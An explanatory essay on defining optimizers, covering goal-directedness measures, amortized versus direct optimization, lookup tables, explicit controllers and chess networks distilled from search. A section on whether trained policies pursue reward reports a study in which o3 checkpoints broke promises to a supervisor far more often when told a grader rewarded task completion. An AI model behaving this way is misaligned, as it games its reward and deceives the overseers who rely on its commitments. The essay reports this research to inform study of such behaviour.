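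In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a number. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by treating every choice as equally likely. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. The observer assumes that the mouse moves towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the measure uses the probability that predicts best. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A rule with two entries, "cheese left, go left" and "cheese right, go right", scores the full 0.69 without any search.

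If goals could refer to a system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, because taking exactly those actions would count as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting an observer define goals over other things, such as where the mouse ends up. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and a lectern, which has only one possible action, scores log 1, or zero.

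The measure gives sensible results in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to two, the best policy's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4. More policies can reach an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it.

The observer still has to choose which outcomes to measure. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency always depends on this choice, while *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. Dennett's distinction mostly answers the objection. Observers may choose different outcomes, but those who choose the same goal and measure the same behaviour will get the same score.

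A more serious limitation is that the score covers only the conditions that were measured. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a false goal may predict behaviour well under those conditions because it happens to correlate with the real one. They suggest that changing the conditions or understanding the network's internals could help tell the two apart.

### Does the credit belong to training?

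*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from things that are optimal by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Its criterion is whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it would meet the criterion.

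Kenton and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of landing on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

If the ice changes so that the mouse lands on its chosen side only 25% of the time, going right succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%. A mouse that learns from repeated trials will switch to going left, but a frozen policy of going right will not change.

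For this reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy generally isn't an agent by their definition, but the policy together with its training process is, because training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They treat thermostats the same way. An existing thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

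Flint instead credits the optimization to the system itself. Natural selection may explain how a tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive a particular tree to grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Likewise, training explains why a policy is good, but it is over by the time the policy has to recover from a push.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different kinds of change. Flint's test disturbs the system's state, while Kenton and colleagues change what its actions do. A thermostat can recover from an open window, but if its heater starts cooling instead, it will make a cold room colder. Similarly, a trained policy may recover from a push but fail if someone swaps its controls. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether to call the policy an optimizer.

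Searching at decision time doesn't guarantee that a system will adapt. If the rules of chess changed and a chess program weren't updated, it would search for good moves in the old game. But a programmer could give it the new rules, and it would use them at once, although any learned evaluations might be out of date. A fixed mapping that doesn't take the rules as input would need retraining.

The criterion requires a causal model that separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing defines which variables are mechanisms, and that essentially the same model may or may not contain an agent, depending on whether someone has labelled its mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes.

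A system's policy can also change while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) tests a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that was trained only on randomly generated decision problems. On a new task, crossing a small grid with a cliff, the network repeatedly received 20 steps of experience and returned updated settings for a simple policy. After 100 updates, with no change to the network's weights, the policy reached the goal in every trial and took an average of 0.06 steps more than the optimal 4.50. Since the updates depend on what the actions led to, such a system could meet the criterion without retraining.

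Language models can also change their behaviour when a prompt includes their earlier attempts and the reward each one received. But *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that this is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. A model that mainly imitates the attempts in its prompt might change its policy without responding to what those attempts achieved, in which case it would not meet the criterion.

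## The view that there are two kinds of optimization

Beren Millidge calls both planners and trained policies optimizers. On this view, the useful question about a system is which kind of optimization it does, because the two kinds have different limits.

Millidge developed the distinction while classifying reinforcement learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) classifies them by whether they optimize afresh for every state or learn one function for all states, and by whether they produce a policy or a plan, meaning a whole sequence of actions. Ordinary model-free methods learn a policy, planners work out a new plan for each state, and some methods from control theory work out a new policy for each state. The fourth combination, a learned function from a state directly to a sequence of actions, had no standard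 algorithm. A system with such a function can carry out a plan with many steps without doing any planning, and the paper's closest parallel was the fixed action pattern in animals, an instinctive series of movements.

### What each kind converges to

Millidge's Conjecture post holds that the two kinds would differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized one would find the best estimate of it that the training data support, expressed as probabilities over possible answers. For instance, a network that learns to predict club players' chess moves would give the exact probability that a club player makes each move, which isn't the same as finding the best move.

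In the x² example, suppose the training answers come from running gradient descent for only three steps from zero, so that every answer is 0.875x² instead of x². A mapping with a squared term can fit those answers perfectly, and further training on them then won't bring it closer to x². The solver can get closer by taking a fourth step.

Millidge uses this argument against the idea of asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. A model trained on internet text up to 2022 estimates what such text would contain, which is speculation by people in 2022. A better model would predict that speculation more accurately. Millidge thinks a model could produce the real textbook only by generalizing wrongly, which should become less likely as models improve.

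One commenter objected that any task can be phrased as modelling a distribution, because a model could copy correct solutions if a dataset of them existed. Another replied that the restriction is still meaningful, since it rules out the textbook. The restriction does hold for a given dataset, but it comes from the data, not from the learned mapping. If the training answers were exact, the same mapping would converge to x².

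Whether Millidge's limit applies also depends on how the model is trained. The mapping with a squared term would converge to x² without any solved examples if it were trained on the objective itself. Amos warns that this method can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse, but that problem doesn't come from copying poor examples. Reinforcement learning is closer to training on the objective, since it scores whatever the policy does. The limit therefore applies more to models that imitate than to policies trained by reward.

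Another commenter pointed out that in reinforcement learning, developers with unlimited compute would use most of it to give the agent more experience, so the dataset would grow without limit instead of staying fixed. AlphaZero's training already works somewhat like this, because its search keeps generating better moves for the network to learn. In principle, a large enough network could converge to the same moves as the search, at least in positions like those it trained on. The two kinds of optimization have different limits when the set of solutions is fixed, but not in general.

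### Compute and data

Millidge expects compute to limit direct optimizers and data to limit amortized ones when resources are finite. A tree-search program can play chess arbitrarily well given only the rules and enough computing power. A network that plays without search has to learn from millions of games, and its play in new positions depends on how well it generalizes from them.

Compute severely limits how far ahead a planner can look. If every position allows 30 moves, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times the work, so a program that examines every possible move gets only about two extra moves from a thousandfold increase in compute. Millidge also notes that planners struggle when there are very many possible actions, when chance matters and when part of the situation is hidden. In the comments, Millidge adds that small errors in predicting each step compound quickly, which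 is why practical planners replan at every step.

A planner that has to learn how the world works complicates this division, because it is also limited by its data. In chess, a programmer can supply the exact rules, so the planner doesn't have to learn them.

### Picking the best of many samples

In one commenter's example, both kinds of optimization have the same objective. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses, usually by estimating what people would prefer. In best-of-N sampling, which is direct optimization, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. For amortized optimization, developers can instead use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, so that a single response tends to score well.

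If no scores tie, the best of 15 responses falls on average at the cutoff for the top 1/16 of what the model would write, and the best of 31 falls at the cutoff for the top 1/32. Reaching a top fraction half as large takes about twice as many samples.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, convert this search into a learned policy. They train a model to match the distribution of responses that best-of-N sampling would return, so the extra sampling isn't needed at decision time. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of this makes the model only as good as best-of-N from the original model. This is an instance of Millidge's data limit. But developers can sample from the improved model, distil the best responses and repeat, which raises the limit each time.

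They can also keep best-of-N sampling at decision time and train the model for it, by rewarding only the response that the system selects. The best mapping to learn may then depend on how much search will follow it. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which problem is which. If it gets one response, it should always use A. If it gets two responses and a reliable checker picks between them, always using A still solves 60%, but choosing A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 for each response solves 76%.

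### Does a trained policy pursue reward?

Millidge's distinction also helps with a dispute about whether reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward. A planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward clearly pursues reward, but a policy trained by reward may not. Reward changed the policy's weights during training, and afterwards the policy repeats and generalizes the behaviour those changes strengthened.

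The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued this for model-free methods, with the slogan that reward is not the optimization target. In his example, someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to bin the trash, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Later the AI works out that it could press the button itself. It has no obvious reason to do so, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at the button.

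Shard theory extends this to trained agents in general. An AXRP (2023) interview with Quintin Pope, one of the theory's leading researchers, contrasted a coherent maximizer with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". In the second case, the AI might have one learned tendency that activates near trash and others that activate elsewhere, without maximizing any single quantity. Millidge reads shard theory as describing amortized agents, and thinks it implies that advanced AI will look more like today's model-free agents than like planners.

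Turner's argument shows only that training by reward doesn't guarantee a policy that pursues reward, so training might still produce one. One critic imagines a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input and chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If a model-free method trains the network while the rewarded lever keeps changing, the network can learn to switch levers after a few failures and keep doing so once its weights are frozen. Turner has since accepted that language models might come to pursue reward in another way, because they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins and training could strengthen reasoning about it.

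There is now evidence for something like this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

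A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader grew during training, which fits Turner's revised view better than the original argument.

These results don't show that the models were searching for high-reward actions. A fixed mapping could represent what the grader rewards and respond to it as it does to any other feature of the task, so a system could pursue reward without optimizing directly. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish models that pursue the grader's approval for its own sake from models that pursue it to protect some other goal.

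### A spectrum, and ways to measure it

DragonGod, a forum writer who summarised Millidge's post, proposed treating the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, because people and most sophisticated AI systems combine them. Millidge agrees that both combine them. People respond mostly from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, but they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Millidge is very unsure, but guesses that advanced AI will also be a mostly amortized hybrid.

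Amos's framework suggests one way to place a system on the spectrum, which is to count the steps at decision time that use the objective. This count, K, is 0 for a fully amortized system. But K doesn't measure how much those steps achieve. To assess that, an observer could measure the share of the total improvement that comes after the system sees the case, and how much the answer improves with extra compute at that point.

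Here are the three measures for the x² example, with an answer of zero as the baseline. The baseline's mean squared error is 1/5.

| System | Mean squared error | K | Share of improvement after seeing x | Effect of one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 1/180 | 0 | 0% | None, as it takes no steps |
| Fitted line, then one gradient step | 1/720 | 1 | 2% | Cuts the error by three quarters |
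| Three gradient steps from zero | 1/320 | 3 | 100% | Cuts the error by three quarters |

The 2% depends heavily on the scale. If the observer counts halvings of the error instead, the single gradient step contributes 2 of about 7.2, or 28%. People comparing systems would have to agree on a scale, just as they have to agree on a baseline for optimization power.

The measures can also disagree. The second system does nearly all its optimizing in advance by the first scale, but it gains as much from another step as the pure solver does. Turner suggested another measure, the fraction of a model-based agent's computation that comes from search at run time, and guessed that whether the agent pursues reward depends on it. No single measure will serve every purpose, so someone who wants to know what a system could do with more compute should measure its improvement directly, regardless of its position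 on the other scales.

### Direct optimizers inside learned mappings

Millidge concedes that a learned mapping may contain a direct optimizer, because for some problems the best way to get the right answer may be to solve the problem when it is posed. Hubinger and colleagues call such an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. Millidge gives language models as a possible early example, since they can learn to solve linear regression problems, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally. People who assumed such a system was purely amortized might underestimate how well it generalizes.

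Millidge thought the design of current networks made powerful internal optimizers hard to implement. A forward pass has a fixed length, no loops, and no support for the branching that tree search needs. A commenter called this overconfident, since feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions and nobody has shown that direct optimizers aren't among them.

The commenter is clearly right about short procedures. Amos describes models that contain K steps of gradient descent, which engineers "unroll" into a chain of K stages to train the whole chain. A network of fixed length can therefore take a limited number of steps. Language models can take more by writing, because each piece of text they output becomes input to the next forward pass. Millidge accepts that an optimizer could form across several passes, and regards chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model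 writes before its answer, as a basic kind of direct optimization.

The word "amortized" describes how developers obtained a mapping, not how the system computes it. One network could start from zero and move its current answer halfway to x² in each of three stages. Another could multiply x² by 0.875. The first runs three steps of gradient descent and the second runs none, but they give the same answer for every x.

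## Lookup tables that store every answer

A lookup table is the extreme form of amortized optimization because every answer is chosen in advance. Someone lists each possible case with its answer, and when a case comes up, the system finds the entry and returns it, without even the arithmetic that a network does when it multiplies x² by 0.875.

### Tables in use

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions. The game is over in 958 of them, so a table of 4,520 moves covers every decision either player could face. If rotated and mirrored boards share an entry, the table needs only 627. A program that reads its moves from a correct table never loses.

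Chess tablebases do the same job for positions with only a few pieces left. Their builders work backwards from the end of the game. A program lists every arrangement of the chosen pieces, with each side to move, and labels the checkmates as lost for the side to move. A position is then a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The program repeats these checks through the list until a pass adds no new labels. Any position still unlabeled is a draw. Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so builders finish those tables first.

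The complete chess tables for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, cover about 424 trillion positions. They take up about 18 terabytes in the compressed Syzygy format, which many strong chess programs can read. Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90, and the whole game has around 5 × 10^44 positions.

A Syzygy entry gives the result of a position and the distance to the next capture or pawn move, but not which move to play. So the chess program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the best. This is a search in the narrow sense, one move deep and with perfect scores. A programmer could store the best moves instead and get the same play without search. Whether the program is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition could then depend on whether the table stores results or moves.

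### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much larger table. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

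Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", although it can respond sensibly to anything said to it for an hour. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built the methods in. This is his reply to the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He compares the lookup table instead to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

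Block's string-searching machine looks only for a match and never compares two replies to see which is better, so it doesn't search in the narrow sense. It may still search in the broad sense. If a judge asked it to plan a shopping trip and then a wedding, it would return a sensible plan each time, and Wentworth's definition literally requires no more than that. A tic-tac-toe table wouldn't meet that definition, because nobody can give it another goal.

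Block argued against the idea that sensible responses are enough for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, Block hasn't described two systems that behave alike and differ only inside. The pair of optimizers described below avoids this problem because engineers can prove that the two give the same outputs.

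The conversation table is also enormous. Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. A version that stores only one reply to each remark is much smaller, because only the judge's 50 sentences can vary, but it still has 10^750 branches.

A table for a language model would run into the same trouble. These models read and write text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, is

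50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470.

Yudkowsky calculates in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) that even a table limited to the 850 words of Basic English and conversations of 20 ten-word remarks would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries, far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

| What the table covers | Approximate number of cases | Has anyone built it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | Yes |
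| Chess with up to seven pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | Yes |
| All of chess | 5 × 10^44 | No |
| Texts of 100 tokens | 10^470 | No |
| Twenty short remarks in Basic English | 7.6 × 10^585 | No |
| Block's hour of conversation | 10^1500 | No |

### What filled the table?

In his post about consciousness, Yudkowsky asks where a giant lookup table (GLUT) could come from. A table that stored a person's response to every possible input would give exactly the same descriptions of an inner life as the person, but most people would deny that the table has an inner life.

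Yudkowsky's answer starts from how unlikely such a table is to arise by chance. His example is a table of the products of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, which has 10,000 entries. If someone filled each entry with a random number between 1 and 10,000, the chance of getting them all right would be 1 in 10^40,000. In practice, a programmer fills the table by running a multiplication algorithm 10,000 times, which is why the entries are right.

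The obvious way to fill a lookup table with a human's responses is to simulate a brain on every possible input and record what it does. Yudkowsky compares the result to a phone, which can talk about consciousness only because there is a conscious person at the other end. If someone instead produced every possible table and picked the one that matched a human, whatever did the picking would have to recognise the right table, and that ability would explain the match. Yudkowsky says there would be nothing conscious behind the table only if it had arisen purely by chance.

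This carries over to optimization fairly well. The good moves in a tablebase come from the backward analysis, which compared the results of every legal move in every position. Good answers are much weaker evidence of an optimizer when the table is tiny, though. The mouse's rule for finding the cheese has two entries with two options each, so one random table in four would be perfect.

Block had already considered a two-way radio, which is similar to the phone. He pointed out that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question, whereas the conversation machine's programmers never hear it and can influence the answer only through what they stored beforehand. This difference may not matter to Yudkowsky, who wants to know where talk of consciousness comes from, but it matters a lot for optimization, because someone who hears the question can take account of anything new in it.

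### A controller and its stored copy

The pair with provably equal outputs comes from control engineering. In model predictive control, a controller measures the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a machine, and uses a model to plan its inputs over the next several steps. It chooses the inputs that minimise an objective function while staying within limits such as the power of a motor. It carries out only the first input, then measures again and makes a new plan. The controller therefore optimizes directly at every step, which can be too slow for small or fast devices.

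In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) solved the problem for every state in advance. Their method applies when the model is linear and the cost is quadratic. As long as the same limits are binding at the best plan, the best input is a linear formula in the state. The algorithm therefore divides the possible states into regions and stores one formula for each. When the device is running, it finds the region that contains its current state and applies that region's formula.

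A one-step example shows why this works. A cart is s metres from its target, and a motor can move it by u metres, where u must lie between −1 and 1. The cost is

(s + u)² + u²,

which penalises the distance left and the effort used. Its slope with respect to u is 2(s + u) + 2u, which is zero at u = −s/2. That respects the limit if s is between −2 and 2. For larger s the cost keeps falling until u reaches −1, so −1 is the best allowed input, and for s below −2 the best is 1. The complete table has three rows:

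| State | Stored rule |
|---|---|
| s below −2 | u = 1 |
| s from −2 to 2 | u = −s/2 |
| s above 2 | u = −1 |

A controller that minimised the cost each time would choose the same inputs as the stored controller. At s = 1 both give −0.5, and at s = 3 both give −1. The two agree in general, and an earlier paper, *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, states that the stored controller inherits all the stability and performance of the online one.

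By the 2019 definition, only the online controller is an optimizer, because it minimizes a cost function that it represents explicitly. The stored rule contains no cost function, so an engineer who inspected it without knowing its origin would find only three regions and some simple arithmetic.

The two have the same effects. At every state they score the same number of bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If somebody pushes the cart, both bring it back in the same way, so each is part of an optimizing system in Flint's sense. An observer who predicts their behaviour from the goal "reach the target efficiently" will be equally accurate for both.

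On Millidge's view, the online controller is a direct optimizer and the stored rule is an amortized one. But the stored rule lacks the weakness that Millidge associates with amortized optimization. The algorithm derived the best input for all the states in a region together instead of estimating it from examples, so the amortization gap is zero. Amortized optimization can therefore be exact, although in trained networks it is usually approximate.

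So while the cart, the limits and the cost function stay the same, the three verdicts don't lead to different predictions about what either controller will do. The controllers differ only in speed and storage, and the stored rule isn't always the better choice. A mass sliding along a line has only a position and a speed, but planning 20 steps ahead for it can produce 205 regions. Tøndel and Johansen (2002) say in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control* that the number of regions grows dramatically as engineers add states, inputs and limits. Rossiter and Grieder warn in *Using Interpolation to Simplify Explicit Model Predictive Control* that using the stored solution may be more burdensome than solving the original problem online.

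Engineers can make a lookup table smaller by accepting approximate answers. Coffey (2011), in *Using Building Simulation and Optimization to Calculate Lookup Tables for Control*, computed the best settings for equipment such as window blinds and cooling systems over a grid of conditions, and interpolated linearly between the grid points. In case studies the tables performed well compared with online control, but Coffey found the approach feasible only for problems that reduce to about five or six variables. With ten values per variable, six variables require a million optimizations and seven require ten million.

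Drawing straight lines between stored answers can be surprisingly accurate on an easy problem. In the x² example, a table with five entries, at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, gives a mean squared error of 1/7680, which is lower than the error after five steps of gradient descent from zero but higher than the error after six.

### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether robots should store their answers this way. A classical planner took a starting state and a goal and produced a sequence of actions, which could fail as soon as something unexpected happened. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed universal plans, which have a goal but no fixed starting state. A planner automatically builds a universal plan beforehand, specifying a reaction to each situation the robot might meet. In one example,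 a baby knocks over the blocks that a robot is trying to stack, and the robot can react to the new arrangement without planning again.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that such plans would be far too big. Suppose a robot has n independent yes-or-no sensors and controls a actuators. It can face 2^n situations, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans. Ginsberg compares this with the number of circuits that could represent them. With g gates, each having two inputs and one output, there are at most

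16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits, because each gate is one of 16 types and each connection has g + n possible sources. Every plan needs its own circuit, so g has to grow until there are enough. For a single yes-or-no decision with 20 sensors, a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates. With 40 sensors it needs about 15 billion.

Ginsberg admits that the plans people want might be much simpler than typical ones, but thinks it is up to Schoppers to show this. Even the baby example is complicated. A person whose blocks kept moving might carry both at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the sensible choice might depend on whose baby it is. In Ginsberg's harder example, a robot must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The plan has to cover more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. The robot could instead have a sensor that reports which block to move next, but then the sensor would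 be doing the planning.

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions. The same argument would prove that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, and a system that exploits it doesn't need a separate entry for every situation. A system can also keep a little information from one moment to the next, which Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan rules out.

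Chapman then spent one day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies a stack of blocks using a few visual markers. One marker sits on the next block to copy, and the program finds another block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block on the new stack and moves the first marker up. The same routine works for any arrangement. Chapman demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, with a decision circuit of only 152 gates.

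The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which could find a block with a given letter on request. Chapman gave the visual system direct access to the simulated blocks instead of making it process images. Some of Ginsberg's worry about sensors therefore applies, but the visual system's abilities are fairly general and don't determine which block to move. Blockhead shows that a system can act correctly in 10^56 situations without planning or using a table.

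Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström later proved a more precise limit in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000). They considered universal plans that eventually reach the goal whenever that is possible. For planning problems in general, no such plan can have both a size and a running time that grow only as a power of the problem's size, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

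The task becomes trivial if the plan no longer has to be both fast and small. Jonsson and colleagues get a fast plan by storing the right action for every state in an exponentially large decision tree, which is a lookup table. They get a small one by using a direct optimizer, which runs a planner afresh in every state and takes the first action of the plan it finds. This may take exponentially long. The planner has to find the shortest plan each time, because one that accepts any plan may switch something on, plan again, switch it off, and repeat this forever.

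The two main opponents, Schoppers and Ginsberg, ended up with fairly similar views. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) described universal plans as trading storage for time, called both extremes undesirable, and defended using somewhat more storage. Ginsberg had never denied that a robot could prepare for likely situations and plan when it met others. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that cover every situation from stored plans that cover only some and mostly save the results of earlier planning. Modern chess programs work in the second way, searching until a line of play reaches a position in a tablebase and then using the stored result.

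### Size, change and the table's maker

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson has argued that philosophers should take the size of Block's table more seriously. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, whereas a program that works out its replies need not, and he considers this a principled reason to treat them differently. Block answers such objections by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible, because it is a counterexample to a claim about what intelligence means. He also considers adding a condition that an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth in computation, and notes that this is a condition on internal processing. Anyone who judges optimizers purely by their effects would therefore have to abandon that standard to exclude the table for its size.

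We can ignore Block's machine when predicting real systems because it is too large. Nobody will ever encounter a table with 10^470 entries, so any real system that can handle arbitrary text must be computing its answers to some extent. But the size objection doesn't apply to a tic-tac-toe table, a tablebase or the three-row controller, which all fit easily on existing hardware.

Small tables can't respond to a new objective. Suppose electricity becomes expensive and the cart's owner triples the penalty on effort, so the cost becomes (s + u)² + 3u². The best unrestricted input is now −s/4. At s = 2, an online controller using the new cost chooses −0.5, for a cost of 3, while the stored rule still gives −1, for a cost of 4. Likewise, if tic-tac-toe players agree that three in a row loses, a standard table will still complete a line at the first opportunity. To play the new game, a search program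 only needs its final scores reversed.

The two controllers match only for one cost function, so comparing them under that cost function did not reveal this difference in behaviour. However, if the motor weakens and nobody updates the online controller's model, that controller will choose exactly the inputs in the table, much as a chess program that nobody updated would keep playing by the old rules. An engineer who expects the cost function to change can also make the table handle those changes by storing a separate rule for each version, though this makes the table larger.

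Block's machine is the extreme case. If a judge explained the reversed game of tic-tac-toe, the machine's list would include conversations in which the reply is a good move under the new rules. The objection from change fails against this giant table, at least for changes that somebody mentions in the conversation, but the objection from size succeeds. Against tables that people can build, the objection from change succeeds and the objection from size fails.

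Some people prefer to say that the table and its maker together form an optimizer spread over time. This description applies to tables of any size, provided that somebody optimized the entries. It fits the view of Kenton and colleagues, who count a trained policy as an agent only together with its training process. It also applies to Filan's bottle cap, whose designer worked out a good shape, so it can't be a reason for calling the table itself an optimizer.

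The table and its maker together do behave differently from the table alone, as long as the maker keeps updating it. If engineers recompute the cart's rule every night, it will adapt to a new electricity price by the next morning, but it will never adapt if they install it and leave. If the chess authorities decided that stalemate counts as a win, the tablebases would be unreliable until their builders had recomputed the 424 trillion positions.

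## How much of a search a fixed mapping can replace

A tablebase replaces search completely, but only for chess positions with up to seven pieces. The rest of the game requires a mapping that generalizes, and such a mapping makes mistakes. How far it falls short of search matters because if a fixed mapping could match search everywhere, a definition of "optimizer" that requires search would correspond to no difference in performance.

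### Compiling Stockfish into a network

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to reproduce the chess engine Stockfish's move evaluations with a neural network. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. Their dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion of these estimates, which would have taken a single Stockfish process about 8,864 days to produce. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

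Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score about

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points is worth 64% of the points, and a lead of 400 is worth 91%.

In a tournament between programs, the transformer reached an Elo rating of 2299, and Stockfish reached 2711 under the time limit used to label the training data. By the Elo formula, the transformer would score 8 or 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, each with and without tree search.

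| System | Policy's top move | Best legal move after scoring each one | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench transformer | – | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |

AlphaZero and Leela each use the same network throughout their row, so these rows show how much search adds. It adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Leela's policy alone would score about 4 points in 100 games against Leela with search.

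A better network might need search less, so these gaps could shrink. AlphaZero's network has only 27.6 million parameters. Neumann and Gros, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), suggest that AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to 100 times larger, if the pattern they found in simpler games also holds for chess. The ChessBench transformers improved with size, from a rating of 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million, but the last doubling added only 40 points. At that rate, matching the teacher would take about ten more doublings, or a network a thousand times larger, and Ruoss and colleagues think it unclear whether scaling would ever close the gap.

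Even a perfect copy of the Stockfish labeller would be rated only 2711, because the labelling method gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second for every legal move, including hopeless ones. When Ruoss and colleagues instead gave it 1.5 seconds per position, about the same total, without fixing how that time was divided among the moves, it reached 2935.

### Why the rating of 2895 is on another scale

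Ruoss and colleagues also report a Lichess rating of 2895 for the transformer in fast games against humans, which they call grandmaster level. When the same transformer played almost entirely against other programs on Lichess, its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the Stockfish version that labelled the data. The 2895 rating doesn't show that the transformer is stronger than that version of Stockfish, because two groups of players that rarely play each other can end up with quite different rating scales. Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a group wouldn't change the predictions for games within it.

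Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the 596-point difference. People and programs seldom play each other, programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and people tend to resign lost games while programs play on. Resignations help the transformer because it has trouble finishing games. It evaluates each position afresh, and when several moves all have a predicted chance of winning near 100%, it may switch from one winning plan to another. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever Stockfish and the network both rated all five above 99%. So the player that earned these ratings did use some search, though only in games it was already winning easily.

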